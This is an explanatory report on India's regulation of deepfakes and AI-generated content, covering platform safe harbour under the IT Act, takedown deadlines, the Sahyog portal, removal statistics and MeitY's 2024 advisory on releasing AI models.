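# India's advisories and rules on deepfakes and AI-generated content

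## How Indian law makes platforms answerable for what users post

India deals with deepfakes and other AI-generated content mainly through its law on online platforms. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Since November 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has sent platforms advisories (letters of instruction) about removing deepfakes and, in March 2024, about releasing AI models. In October 2025 it proposed a formal rule on labelling synthetic content, and platforms have had labelling duties since 20 February 2026.

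These advisories and rules apply more to the companies that carry content than to the people who make it. Indian law protects such companies from liability for what their users post if they meet certain conditions. In its advisories, MeitY restates these conditions and warns that platforms that ignore them will lose the protection.

### Intermediaries and safe harbour

The protection comes from the *Information Technology Act, 2000* (the IT Act). *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023) points out that the Act does not mention social media. It covers platforms as "intermediaries", meaning anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service with respect to that record. This wording dates from the *Information Technology (Amendment) Bill, 2008*, which added a list of examples, including telecom companies, search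 engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. A social network fits the definition because it stores and passes on other people's posts. The definition applies to each record separately, so a company can be an intermediary for a video that a user uploads but not for one it produces itself.

Section 79 of the Act protects intermediaries from liability for third-party information that they host or make available. Lawyers call this protection safe harbour. It applies only if the company does no more than provide access to a system over which others send or store material, or if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. In both cases the company must also observe "due diligence" and follow any guidelines that the central government prescribes.

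A company loses safe harbour if it conspired in, aided or induced the unlawful act. It also loses this protection under section 79(3)(b) if it fails to quickly remove material from its system after learning, or being notified by the government, that someone is using the material to commit an unlawful act.

Safe harbour is a defence, so losing it is not in itself an offence. A prosecutor or claimant still has to show that the platform broke some other law, such as one on obscenity or defamation. But the platform can no longer defend itself simply by saying that someone else posted the content.

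It is debatable how far a modern social network meets the "limited role" condition, because its software decides which posts each user sees. In Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026), a senior official said that an intermediary which ranks or promotes posts is "no longer just a pipeline". According to the newspaper's sources, the government was holding preliminary discussions in November 2026 on whether to withdraw blanket protection from such platforms and keep it for peer-to-peer messaging services.

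### "Actual knowledge" after Shreya Singhal

Section 79(3)(b) applies once a platform has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material, a phrase the Act does not define. If the phrase is read broadly, any complaint from anyone would give a platform that knowledge. The platform would then have to judge whether the complaint was right, and the safe course would be to delete whatever anyone objected to.

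The Supreme Court rejected that reading in March 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*. The case is best known for striking down section 66A of the IT Act, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online. The Court upheld section 79 but narrowed it, holding that a platform has actual knowledge when it learns that a court has ordered it to remove the material. The judges reasoned that companies such as Google and Facebook receive millions of requests and could not be expected to judge which were legitimate.

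A government notice still counts as well as a court order, so a judge need not be involved. The Court requires any order or notice under section 79(3)(b) to keep to the grounds in Article 19(2) of the Constitution, which lists the permissible reasons for restricting speech. The list includes public order, decency or morality, defamation and incitement to an offence, but not falsehood alone. An order or notice against a sexual or defamatory deepfake therefore meets the Court's limits fairly easily, while one against a deepfake that is merely untrue does not.

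### The rules that the advisories invoke

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (the IT Rules) set out the due diligence that section 79 requires. The government amended them in October 2022 and April 2023, and the April 2023 text was in force when the first deepfake advisories went out.

Most of the relevant duties apply to every intermediary. The IT Rules add duties for a "significant social media intermediary", a social media service with more registered users in India than a threshold the government set at five million in February 2021. A company above that threshold must appoint a Chief Compliance Officer who lives in India and can be personally liable if the company neglects its due diligence. It must also keep a contact person available to the police at all hours, appoint a grievance officer who lives in India, and publish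 a monthly report on complaints.

**Rule 3(1)(b)** lists eleven kinds of content that users should not post. Three cover most deepfakes: content that is obscene or invades bodily privacy, content that misleads people about its origin or knowingly spreads misinformation, and content that impersonates another person. Each amendment has strengthened the platform's duty. In 2021 a platform only had to tell users, in its terms of use, not to post such material. From October 2022 it also had to make "reasonable efforts" to cause users not to post it, and from April 2023 it had to make reasonable efforts "by itself" as well.

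MeitY has described this rule in different ways. In *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023), a written answer to the upper house of Parliament on 8 December, the ministry presented it as a duty to inform users. (The answer cites impersonation as item (vii) of the list, which the 2022 amendment had renumbered as item (vi).) Two months later, in *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), an answer to the lower house, the ministry said the rule "prohibits eleven types of content on the Indian Internet". The rule's text requires platforms to make reasonable efforts, which is more than putting a notice in the terms of use but less than keeping the content off the platform altogether.

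**Rule 3(1)(d)** requires a platform to remove unlawful material when it receives a court order or a notice from an authorised government agency. The deadline was 36 hours in 2023 and has been three hours since 20 February 2026 (Bordoloi, 2026, *The 3-Hour Countdown*). The rule follows *Shreya Singhal* in treating the order or notice as the source of the platform's knowledge. Its grounds for removal largely repeat Article 19(2), but they also include any information prohibited under any law in force, which is broader than the Court's list.

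A proviso to the same rule protects platforms that remove material voluntarily or in response to a complaint. Without it, a platform that moderated its own pages might seem to be "selecting" content and so risk losing its safe harbour.

**Rule 3(2)(b)** lets individuals, or anyone acting for them, complain directly to a platform about material that exposes their private parts, shows them nude or in a sexual act, or impersonates them electronically, "including artificially morphed images". Under the 2023 text, the platform then had 24 hours to take all reasonable and practicable measures to remove the material. The rule applies to content that is "prima facie" (on first appearance) of this kind, so the platform did not have to be certain that the complaint was right. The rule does not use the word "deepfake", but it describes deepfakes of private persons more closely than any other provision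 of the 2023 text.

The official who spoke to Business Standard in November 2026 said that victims mostly have to go to the police or to court, and that the government would create a way for them to approach platforms directly. The text of the rule already gave them that option. Either the official was thinking of content the rule doesn't cover, or the rule works less well in practice than on paper.

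Under the complaint route, a platform has to act without a court order or an official notice. This is consistent with *Shreya Singhal*, which required an order or notice for the knowledge that triggers section 79(3)(b). A platform that neglects a complaint under Rule 3(2)(b) fails in its due diligence, which is a separate condition of safe harbour under section 79.

In 2023 platforms had longer to resolve other complaints, with 72 hours for requests to remove most of the content listed in Rule 3(1)(b) and 15 days for complaints in general. A person dissatisfied with the outcome could appeal within 30 days to a Grievance Appellate Committee, a three-member panel that the central government appoints.

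Under **Rule 7**, an intermediary that fails to observe the IT Rules loses the protection of section 79(1) and is liable to punishment under any applicable law, including the IT Act and the criminal code. MeitY described this loss as automatic in its February 2024 answer, but neither section 79 nor Rule 7 names an authority that declares safe harbour lost. In practice, the question comes up when someone sues or prosecutes a platform and the platform pleads section 79 in its defence. Rule 7 also leaves unclear whether a platform that lapses once loses its protection for the item in question or for everything it hosts.

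### Removal notices and blocking orders

Section 69A of the IT Act also lets the central government order an agency or an intermediary to block public access to information. The grounds are narrower than those for a removal notice and cover the sovereignty and integrity of India, its defence and security, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and incitement to serious offences connected with these. The government could use this power against a faked video of a minister calling for a riot, but ordinarily not against a faked nude image of a private person, who would have to rely on section 79 and the IT Rules.

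An intermediary that ignores a blocking order commits an offence punishable by up to seven years in prison and a fine. Ignoring a removal notice under section 79(3)(b) carries no penalty of its own, so a platform may keep the material up if it is willing to defend it in court without safe harbour.

Section 69A carries the harsher penalty but also requires more procedure. The government must record its reasons in writing and follow separate 2009 rules, under which a committee of officials examines blocking requests. The Supreme Court relied on these safeguards when it upheld section 69A in *Shreya Singhal*. Section 79(3)(b) has no comparable procedure. X Corp, which runs the social network X, argued that the government was using removal notices to avoid section 69A's safeguards. A single judge of the Karnataka High Court dismissed its petition in September 2025.

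Users often do not learn why a post was removed. The IT Rules require a significant social media intermediary to notify the user before it removes a post on its own initiative under Rule 3(1)(b), and to let the user dispute the decision. The rules do not require this when the government orders the removal. According to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026), a High Court has held that notifying affected users is essential to natural justice, the principle that people should have a chance to answer a decision against them. MeitY has since issued an advisory asking platforms to share takedown notices with the users concerned, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A.

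### Acts, rules and advisories

The IT Act ranks highest of the three instruments. Both Houses of Parliament passed it, the President assented to it, and only Parliament can amend it.

Section 87 of the Act allows the central government to make rules by publishing a notification in the Official Gazette, the government's journal of record, and specifically lists guidelines for intermediaries under section 79. The government must lay the rules before each House of Parliament for thirty sitting days. If both Houses agree, they can modify or annul a rule, though anything already done under it remains valid. Rules can take effect without a vote in Parliament, and the IT Rules came into force the day they were published. Rules may only carry out the Act, and a court can strike down one that goes further.

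The government could cut the removal deadline from 36 hours to three by notification. It would have to go to Parliament to withdraw safe harbour from platforms that rank their users' posts, as the sources who spoke to Business Standard acknowledged. Without going to Parliament, it can still make safe harbour harder to keep by adding to the due diligence that section 79 requires.

An advisory ranks lowest and is not itself a rule. The ministry writes it and sends it to the platforms without notifying it in the Gazette or laying it before Parliament.

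The table lists the main instruments on deepfakes and AI-generated content by date. The March 2026 draft was still pending in late August, when an official quoted in Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) said the ministry might notify the proposal on advisories separately.

| Date | Instrument | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2023 | Advisory | Platforms to act on deepfakes within the deadlines of the IT Rules |
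| 26 December 2023 | Advisory | Platforms to remind users of the content listed in Rule 3(1)(b), at registration and at every login |
| 1 March 2024 | Advisory | Platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" AI models |
| 15 March 2024 | Advisory | Replaces the advisory of 1 March and drops the demand for permission |
| October 2025 | Draft rules | Proposed duty to label synthetic content |
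| 10 February 2026 | Rules | MeitY notifies the labelling duties and shorter removal deadlines |
| 20 February 2026 | Rules | The February amendment takes effect |
| 30 March 2026 | Draft rules | Proposed duty to comply with the ministry's advisories, directions and guidelines |

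## Removing deepfakes: the 2023 advisories and the deadlines since

In early November 2023, a video that appeared to show the film actor Rashmika Mandanna spread on Indian social media. Someone had put Mandanna's face on a video of Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer. Other actors, including Amitabh Bachchan, raised concerns, and on 7 November MeitY sent social media companies an advisory, as Campaign India's *Government issues advisory to social media platforms after Rashmika Mandanna's deepfake video* (2023) reported. JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* reported that Delhi police arrested four people over the video.

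### The advisory of 7 November 2023

MeitY had written to the platforms' compliance officers about deepfakes earlier that year. The minister of state for IT, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, called the November letter the second in six months. In December MeitY told Parliament that its advisories had gone to significant social media intermediaries, the largest platforms. The ministry asked them to state in their user agreements what content the rules forbid, tell users about it, and act on orders and complaints within the rules' deadlines. It said they "may also" adopt technology to find such content, which left detection optional.

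Chandrasekhar gave a deadline that did not match the rules. Campaign India quoted him as saying that platforms had to remove misinformation within 36 hours of a report "from either a user or government authority". At the time, the rules applied that limit only to court orders and government notices. Platforms had 24 hours to act on a complaint from the person impersonated and 72 hours to act on another user's complaint of misinformation.

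The ministry was inconsistent about the deadline. It told Parliament on 8 December 2023 that the limit was 24 hours. MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), an answer to the upper house on 9 February, gives 36 hours in one paragraph and 24 in another for the same kind of complaint. The 24-hour limit in the rules applies, because a minister's statement cannot lengthen a deadline that a rule sets. Mandanna could have complained and expected the platforms to act within 24 hours.

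### The advisory of 26 December 2023

MeitY sent the next advisory to all intermediaries, not just the largest. It did not release the full text, so the best record is two answers the ministry gave Parliament in February 2024. Both date the advisory to 26 December 2023. One law firm gives 23 December, a Saturday, but JURIST reported that the ministry issued the advisory on a Tuesday, which fits the 26th.

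MeitY listed nine points for the upper house:

1. Platforms must ensure that users do not post the content listed in Rule 3(1)(b).
2. They must tell users what that content is at first registration and remind them regularly, in particular at every login.
3. They must make users aware of the criminal penalties for posting it.
4. Their terms of service must make clear that platforms have to report legal violations to the police.
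5. They should identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes.
6. They must let users, victims and people acting for them report violations easily, including from within the app.
7. They must obey the Grievance Appellate Committee, the government-appointed appeals panel, within the time it sets, and publish a report.
8. They should take extra steps against advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps.
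9. Platforms that do not comply will lose safe harbour.

Much of this restates the IT Rules, but the first and fifth points go beyond them. The rules required reasonable efforts to stop users from posting forbidden content, while the ministry now wanted platforms to "ensure" that users did not post it. Finding deepfakes had been optional in November, but the ministry now said platforms "should" do it. The reminder at every login never became a rule, though since February 2026 the rules have required platforms to inform users of their obligations at least once every three months.

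It is hard to tell whether either advisory sped up removals. MeitY told the upper house that it was "regularly monitoring" compliance, but did not say how many deepfakes had been removed or how many platforms had failed to comply. In December 2023 a member, Vandana Chavan, asked whether the government audited how long platforms took to remove objectionable content. MeitY gave one combined answer to all parts of her question and did not mention an audit.

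### The deadlines since February 2026

The government changed the rules for takedown orders twice in four months. The first amendment, in force from 15 November 2025, added safeguards that the government's Digital India website describes as making removal "transparent, proportionate and accountable". The amended text, published in World Trade Scanner's *India Tightens Content Takedown Rules*, kept the 36-hour limit. The second amendment, in force since 20 February 2026, cut that limit and three others. According to MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, a government notice must give reasons and come from an officer of at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General, a senior police rank.

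Suppose a platform receives a complaint or an order about a face-swapped video at 10:00 on a Monday. The table gives its deadline for acting under each route.

| What the platform receives | 2023 rules | Rules since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about nudity or impersonation from the person shown, or someone acting for them | 24 hours: Tuesday, 10:00 | 2 hours: Monday, 12:00 |
| Court order or government notice | 36 hours: Tuesday, 22:00 | 3 hours: Monday, 13:00 |
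| Another user's complaint that the video is content listed in Rule 3(1)(b) | 72 hours: Thursday, 10:00 | 36 hours: Tuesday, 22:00 |
| Any other complaint | 15 days: Tuesday two weeks later, 10:00 | 7 days: next Monday, 10:00 |

The person in the video has the fastest route to removal, but the deadline runs from the complaint or order, not the upload, so someone has to notice the video first. A video uploaded on Friday evening could lawfully stay online all weekend if nobody complained until Monday. The 36 hours that Chandrasekhar gave in 2023 for a user's report is now the correct figure for a report by a stranger.

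These limits date from February 2026, although some news reports from that August give the impression that they were new. NDTV described them as announced that day, during a dispute between the government and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over the removal of a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. ThePrint (2026) reported that the government "has slashed" the time for sensitive content, but also quoted the official statement, which dates the amendments to 10 February. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) makes clear that the minister, Jitin Prasada, was describing existing law to the lower house. *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026) had reported the three-hour limit on 11 February.

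### The Sahyog portal

Most government notices reach platforms through Sahyog, an online portal that the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre set up under the Home Ministry, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Central agencies and state police forces use it to send removal notices under section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act. MeitY writes the rules on these notices, but a senior official says in Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026) that the ministry does not send them.

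Meta has connected its systems to the portal, so it receives notices without anyone forwarding them. In August 2026, the press reported that this link led to automatic blocking. The government's fact-checking unit called the reports misleading. It said that the link dated from 2025 and that Meta had asked for it (Mishra, 2026, *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months*).

Several courts have considered the portal, but none has yet ruled on whether the three-hour limit is lawful. X Corp and DigiPub, an association of online news publishers, have appealed against the Karnataka High Court's dismissal of X Corp's petition. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani brought separate challenges in the Bombay High Court. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed all four cases while it considered the government's request that it hear them itself, according to Bar & Bench's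 *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The portal continues to operate during the stay. The Bombay court then adjourned its two cases indefinitely, as Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reported.

In a fifth case, a public-interest petition directly about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court directed X to join Sahyog. On 14 August 2026, X asked the court to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

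### What the removal figures show

Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India between January and June 2026, up from 28,000 in the first half of 2025 and 41,400 in the second. Surya and Usmani, in *Blocked, never told why*, took these numbers from Meta's transparency report and found that only Indonesia had more restrictions, with 20.6 million.

The government's figure is much smaller. Mishra reported that officials sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses for takedown between March and July 2026. State governments sent about 244,000 of them, or 82%. Some headlines, including the one on Mishra's article, present the states' share as the total.

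The gap is too large to be explained by the two counts overlapping for only four months. If all 298,000 addresses had gone to Meta and each had led to one restriction, they would account for about one in eighteen of the items Meta restricted. Part of the gap may come from what each side counts. One address can lead to a whole page or account with many posts, and Meta may restrict copies of a post as well as the one in the notice. Meta may also be counting restrictions that follow court orders or blocking orders under section 69A, which the government's figure may leave out. Surya and Usmani suggest another cause, that Meta's automated systems have been flagging far more content since protests by young people in May 2026. The published totals do not show how much each cause contributes.

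The three-hour limit may not explain the jump, although it took effect in the same half-year. The May protests also fell in that period, and the link to Sahyog was recent too. If the link was already working through the second half of 2025, it can't fully explain the jump, because Meta's total for those months was only 41,400.

Neither figure counts deepfakes separately. The government's figure also leaves out complaints about nudity or impersonation that victims make directly to platforms, which is the route they are most likely to use. Meta's figure covers content that the company restricts in India because of local law. A sexual deepfake that breaks Meta's own rules would normally be removed worldwide, so it might not be included. The figures therefore show a steep rise in removals, but not whether deepfakes are removed faster than they were in 2023.

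### The dispute over excessive removal

The main objection to the short deadlines is that they leave platforms too little time to check an order before obeying it. A legal analysis published by Chambers accepts that the three-hour limit helps the government act on harmful content, but raises concerns about due process, free expression and whether platforms can comply. Platforms also have an incentive to remove content, because they risk losing safe harbour if they leave unlawful material up but face no penalty under the IT Rules for taking down lawful satire. The 2026 amendment also provides that platforms do not lose safe harbour by removing content with automated tools.

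A district police chief in Haryana told Facebook to disable the page of a local news company, Haryana 24 News, because one of its directors was accused of extortion and allegedly used the page to intimidate the victim. Facebook blocked the page in India. Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports that the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the order aside in October 2026. The judge called the police order "sheer highhandedness". The officer was a Superintendent, below the rank that the rules require, and Facebook could have seen this from the officer's title.

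This may not be an isolated mistake. In *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026), the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta said X had passed on two police notices about his posts, both from inspectors, who rank lower still. One post showed a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other pilgrims blocking a highway. Gupta said senior officers in both districts knew nothing about the notices.

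Critics also say that the system restricts political and satirical posts. Surya and Usmani report that the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy posted a satirical comment on a regional party and found within hours that X had restricted it at MeitY's request. (If the request was a blocking order under section 69A, it is consistent with the ministry's statement that it does not send takedown notices.) Instagram removed a video about caste and the reservation of seats for women by Raman Kumar, a user in Delhi, who never learned who had asked for its removal or why. Nothing in either account suggests that the post was a deepfake.

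The government replies that most takedowns over the past two years have targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. It also says that only authorised officers can send notices. That is the rule, but the Haryana case shows that it has not always been followed. Surya and Usmani contrast the first claim with an analysis by SFLC.in, a digital rights group, which found that most of the content taken down after the May protests was political. Both could be right, since the government's claim covers two years of notices and SFLC.in's analysis covers only the aftermath of the protests. An independent check would require the notices themselves, and a freedom-of-information request about those sent through Sahyog went unanswered.

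There is a good case for removing faked nudes quickly. Other users can copy such a video within minutes, removing it a day later does little for the victim, and a moderator can usually recognise it at a glance. But the two-hour limit also applies to impersonation, so a politician could use it against a face-swapped parody, and the platform would have only two hours to decide whether the joke was obvious. The three-hour limit applies to a notice on any ground in Rule 3(1)(d), including defamation and public order, where the right decision often depends on context that a moderator doesn't have. The government's examples justify fast removal of faked nudes much better than of content that requires this kind of judgement.

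### The advisories of October and December 2026

Opposition parties and a political pressure group called a protest in Delhi for 10 October 2026 to demand the Chief Election Commissioner's resignation. Two days before it, MeitY sent large platforms an advisory about false, misleading, manipulated or out-of-context content on the protests. According to official sources quoted in Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content* (2026), the ministry asked platforms to identify unlawful content, prioritise complaints from authorised government bodies and label synthetic content, particularly content purporting to show current events. Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) adds that the ministry called for user awareness campaigns and said that any action platforms took must comply with the IT Act and Rules.

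The ministry justified the request by citing the risk to public order, which, unlike falsehood alone, is a constitutional ground for restricting speech. But the government was also asking platforms to prioritize its own complaints during a protest directed partly at the authorities. SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) documents restrictions on posts, including jokes and memes, by journalists, opposition politicians and activists around the protest. It does not show that the advisory caused these restrictions, since platforms were also receiving takedown orders.

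The advisory on sharing takedown notices with users, reported on 2 December 2026, also asks platforms to tell users what action the platform has taken and what violation the notice alleges, according to Hindustan Times. The Haryana judgment had already gone further in one respect. The judge held that the rule itself requires the user to receive a copy when the notice goes to the platform, whereas the ministry has only given advice.

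## Releasing an AI model: the 2024 permission demand and the legal force of advisories

In February 2024 a journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Part of its answer was that some experts had described Modi's policies as fascist. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links this episode to MeitY's next advisory, issued on 1 March, a few weeks before a general election.

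The IT secretary, S. Krishnan, gave a broader reason, saying that AI tools gave different results depending on where people used them and that this could become a serious concern in the election, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Spotlight* (2024). In January, before the Gemini episode, the ministry had indicated that it might amend Rule 3(1)(b) to cover AI models if a planned Digital India Act took too long, as the law firm AZB & Partners noted in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), so Gemini's answer may explain the advisory's timing better than the idea behind it.

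### The advisory of 1 March 2024

MeitY's two-page letter *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) supplemented the December 2023 deepfake advisory. MeitY addressed the letter to "all intermediaries / platforms", although neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules define "platform".

The first clause required companies to ensure that AI models on their services did not let users post the content listed in Rule 3(1)(b) or break the IT Act, although the rule itself required only reasonable efforts. The second clause barred them from permitting "any bias or discrimination" or any threat to the integrity of elections, whether through AI or otherwise. MeitY didn't explain what counted as bias, and AZB & Partners pointed out that the IT Rules do not specifically list biased content that affects elections as unlawful.

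The third clause caused most of the trouble. It let companies offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms to users in India only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India". Even with permission, companies had to label the output as possibly fallible or unreliable, and MeitY suggested a "consent popup" to tell users this.

Under the remaining, more routine clauses, companies had to tell users that posting unlawful content could lead to its removal, the loss of their account or prosecution, and had to mark synthetic media that could serve as misinformation. MeitY wanted companies to comply immediately and report on the action taken within 15 days, by 16 March. It warned of prosecution for breaking the Act or the Rules, but named no penalty for ignoring the advisory itself.

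The advisory does not make clear which models needed permission. "Under-testing" suggests a model that its developer is still testing, while the press mostly wrote "under-tested", which suggests one the developer has not tested enough. "Unreliable" is broader still. As the media-law site IPRMENTLAW observed, no AI company seems able to guarantee factually accurate output, so on a literal reading every chatbot in India needed permission.

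The advisory did not explain how companies should apply for permission. It specified no office to decide applications, no form, no time limit and no appeal. The lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, added that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory for showing that a model was reliable. A later note on Mondaq mentions a proposal that applicants might have to give a demonstration or undergo a stress test, but the advisory contains no such requirement.

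### Objections and clarifications

Start-ups objected at once. According to Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach*, some warned that the advisory could put them out of business before they had a working product, and that it favoured large firms that could afford to comply. MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024) reported that Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India".

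Two ministers then narrowed the advisory in public statements. Chandrasekhar, the minister of state, wrote on X that it was aimed at "significant and large platforms" and did not apply to start-ups. On 4 March the senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said it was meant for significant social media intermediaries and was not binding.

These statements differed on which companies were covered. OpenAI was a large company in 2024, but ChatGPT was not a social network, so it could fall within Chandrasekhar's description and outside Vaishnaw's. A start-up could also have a very large number of users. Tripathy noted that the posts on X had no statutory effect. Companies were therefore relying on a minister's informal remarks for an exemption from a letter that covered everyone.

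### The replacement of 15 March

MeitY issued a new advisory on 15 March, the day before the reports were due. The table compares the two advisories but omits the clause on marking synthetic media.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressees | All intermediaries and platforms | Same |
| Government permission | Required for "under-testing / unreliable" models | Dropped |
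| Label on fallibility | Required | Required |
| Telling users through a pop-up | Suggested | Suggested, or an equivalent mechanism |
| Unlawful content | Content barred by Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | Also content barred by other laws |
| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Same |
| Telling users the consequences of unlawful posts | Required | Required |
| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | Dropped |
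| Start of compliance | Immediately | Immediately |

Some lawyers described other changes that the text of the first advisory does not support. MeitY had already warned on 1 March that non-compliance could lead to prosecution under other criminal laws, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the second advisory added this consequence. The first advisory also already covered all platforms, but the law firm JSA, in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, described an extension from large platforms to all of them. Only the ministers' statements had suggested that the first advisory was limited to large platforms.

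A more important disagreement concerns permission. According to Mondaq, the revised advisory kept the permission requirement for eight large platforms. That number probably came from the list of recipients in Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). MeitY sent the letter to Meta's Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, and to ShareChat, Snap, Twitter, Google (for Gemini) and Microsoft (for OpenAI). The same eight had received the 1 March advisory.

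The ministry's replacement advisory dropped the permission demand for everyone. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* explains that the new clause let companies offer unreliable models to users in India once they had labelled them. The clause makes no exception for large platforms. MeitY also stated that the new advisory replaced the old one, in a line that Udayavani quoted (with "suppression" where the ministry must have meant "supersession"), so no text requiring permission remained in force.

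Suppose a start-up with 50,000 users and a social network with 50 million each wanted to launch a chatbot that still made factual mistakes. On 10 March, the advisory required both to get permission, label the chatbot's output and report to the ministry by 16 March. If the start-up trusted the ministers' statements, it could ignore all three requirements. The social network could not claim the exemption for start-ups, although Vaishnaw had said that the advisory did not bind large companies like it either. There was also no procedure for it to apply for permission.

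By 20 March neither company needed permission or had to file a report. To follow the new advisory, both still had to label the chatbot's output. MeitY had not included the exemption for start-ups in the advisory, so AZB & Partners advised that it remained relevant to all intermediaries, though the firm considered it non-binding.

The label was easy to provide. IPRMENTLAW raised the question of whether ChatGPT's warning near its input box that it could make mistakes would be enough. It probably was, because the ministry required only an appropriate label and left the pop-up optional. Tripathy also thought a minimal disclaimer would be enough.

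The clause on bias was much harder to satisfy. Tripathy pointed out that many Indian languages attach a gender to nouns, so a model can give a gendered answer where the user expected a neutral one, and that some biases appear only after people start using a model in a particular setting. A developer can test for such problems and reduce them, but it cannot "ensure" that none remain. The election clause had a similar difficulty. IPRMENTLAW asked whether a factual statement about a political leader could count as a threat to the electoral process. Gemini's answer about Modi was such a case, and Google could not have determined from either advisory whether the answer was acceptable.

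Nachiappan saw the quick reversal as a sign of a nimble government that wanted to encourage AI while guarding against its risks. But MeitY could reverse itself in two weeks in response to criticism because it had not followed a rule-making procedure. A consultation might have brought out the same objections before companies had to worry about complying.

### Could the ministry require a licence by letter?

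The 2024 permission demand was almost certainly not legally binding. An advisory ranks below the Act and the rules, and neither gave MeitY the power to license AI models. Tripathy considered the permission clause an overreach for this reason. Both March advisories referred to the due diligence duties in Rule 3, but those duties apply to platforms, and none requires asking the government before launching a product.

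In *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), JSA noted that Rule 13 of the IT Rules allows the government to issue advisories to publishers, but doubted that this covered AI governance. The doubt is justified because Rule 13 belongs to the part of the rules on online news and streaming services, and releasing a language model does not make a company a news publisher.

A formal rule would have strengthened the government's legal position, though perhaps not enough. Section 79 lets the government set conditions for safe harbour, so it might try to make approval of AI models one of them. A company that launched without approval would then lose safe harbour but would not commit an offence. A general ban on launching without permission would go well beyond setting such conditions and would probably need an Act of Parliament.

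Some other parts of the advisory repeated duties already in the rules, such as telling users what they may not post. Those duties bound companies whether or not they had received the advisory, and Tripathy warned that a company that ignored it might also break the underlying rule. The label warning users that AI output may be unreliable still rests on the advisory alone, because the February 2026 amendment covers synthetic media, not the reliability of a chatbot's answers.

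### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

MeitY's advisories and the due diligence rules apply to intermediaries, which carry other people's content, but a chatbot writes its own answers. MyInd reported that AI models are not intermediaries, while Tripathy treated the advisory as applying directly to ChatGPT. Tripathy also expected it to affect developers outside the definition through their contracts, because intermediaries that used their models would ask for audits, warranties and compensation if something went wrong.

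In July 2026 a member of the lower house asked the government whether chatbots were intermediaries. The member also asked about separate guidelines to distinguish AI systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for IT, replied that the IT Act is technology-neutral and that a system's status depends on "the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He did not announce guidelines or say whether an ordinary chatbot is an intermediary.

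Under the Act, whether an AI company is an intermediary depends on the particular record. If a company lets users publish pictures that they made with its image generator, it stores those pictures on their behalf and is probably an intermediary for them. Its claim to be an intermediary is weaker for a chatbot's reply, because the company's model composes the reply, even though the user starts the exchange. Section 79 also covers only information that comes from third parties, so even a company that counts as an intermediary might have no safe harbour for what its chatbot writes.

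This weakens the advisories' main threat, because a developer that never had safe harbour for its chatbot's answers cannot lose it by ignoring MeitY. But the developer also cannot use section 79 as a defence if someone sues over a defamatory answer, so it has good reason to be careful anyway.

The government has applied similar reasoning to other services. In September 2026, it questioned whether Meta was an intermediary for ads on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026).

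### Draft Rule 3(4): making advisories binding

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed a rule that would give its advisories the legal force they lacked in 2024. Draft Rule 3(4), published in *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), would require intermediaries to follow any written instruction from the ministry on the duties in Part II of the IT Rules, whether the ministry calls it an advisory, a guideline, a code of practice or something else. Compliance would become part of the due diligence required for safe harbour.

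As safeguards, the draft would require each instrument to be in writing, state its legal basis, specify whom it covers and what they must do, and be consistent with the Act and the rules.

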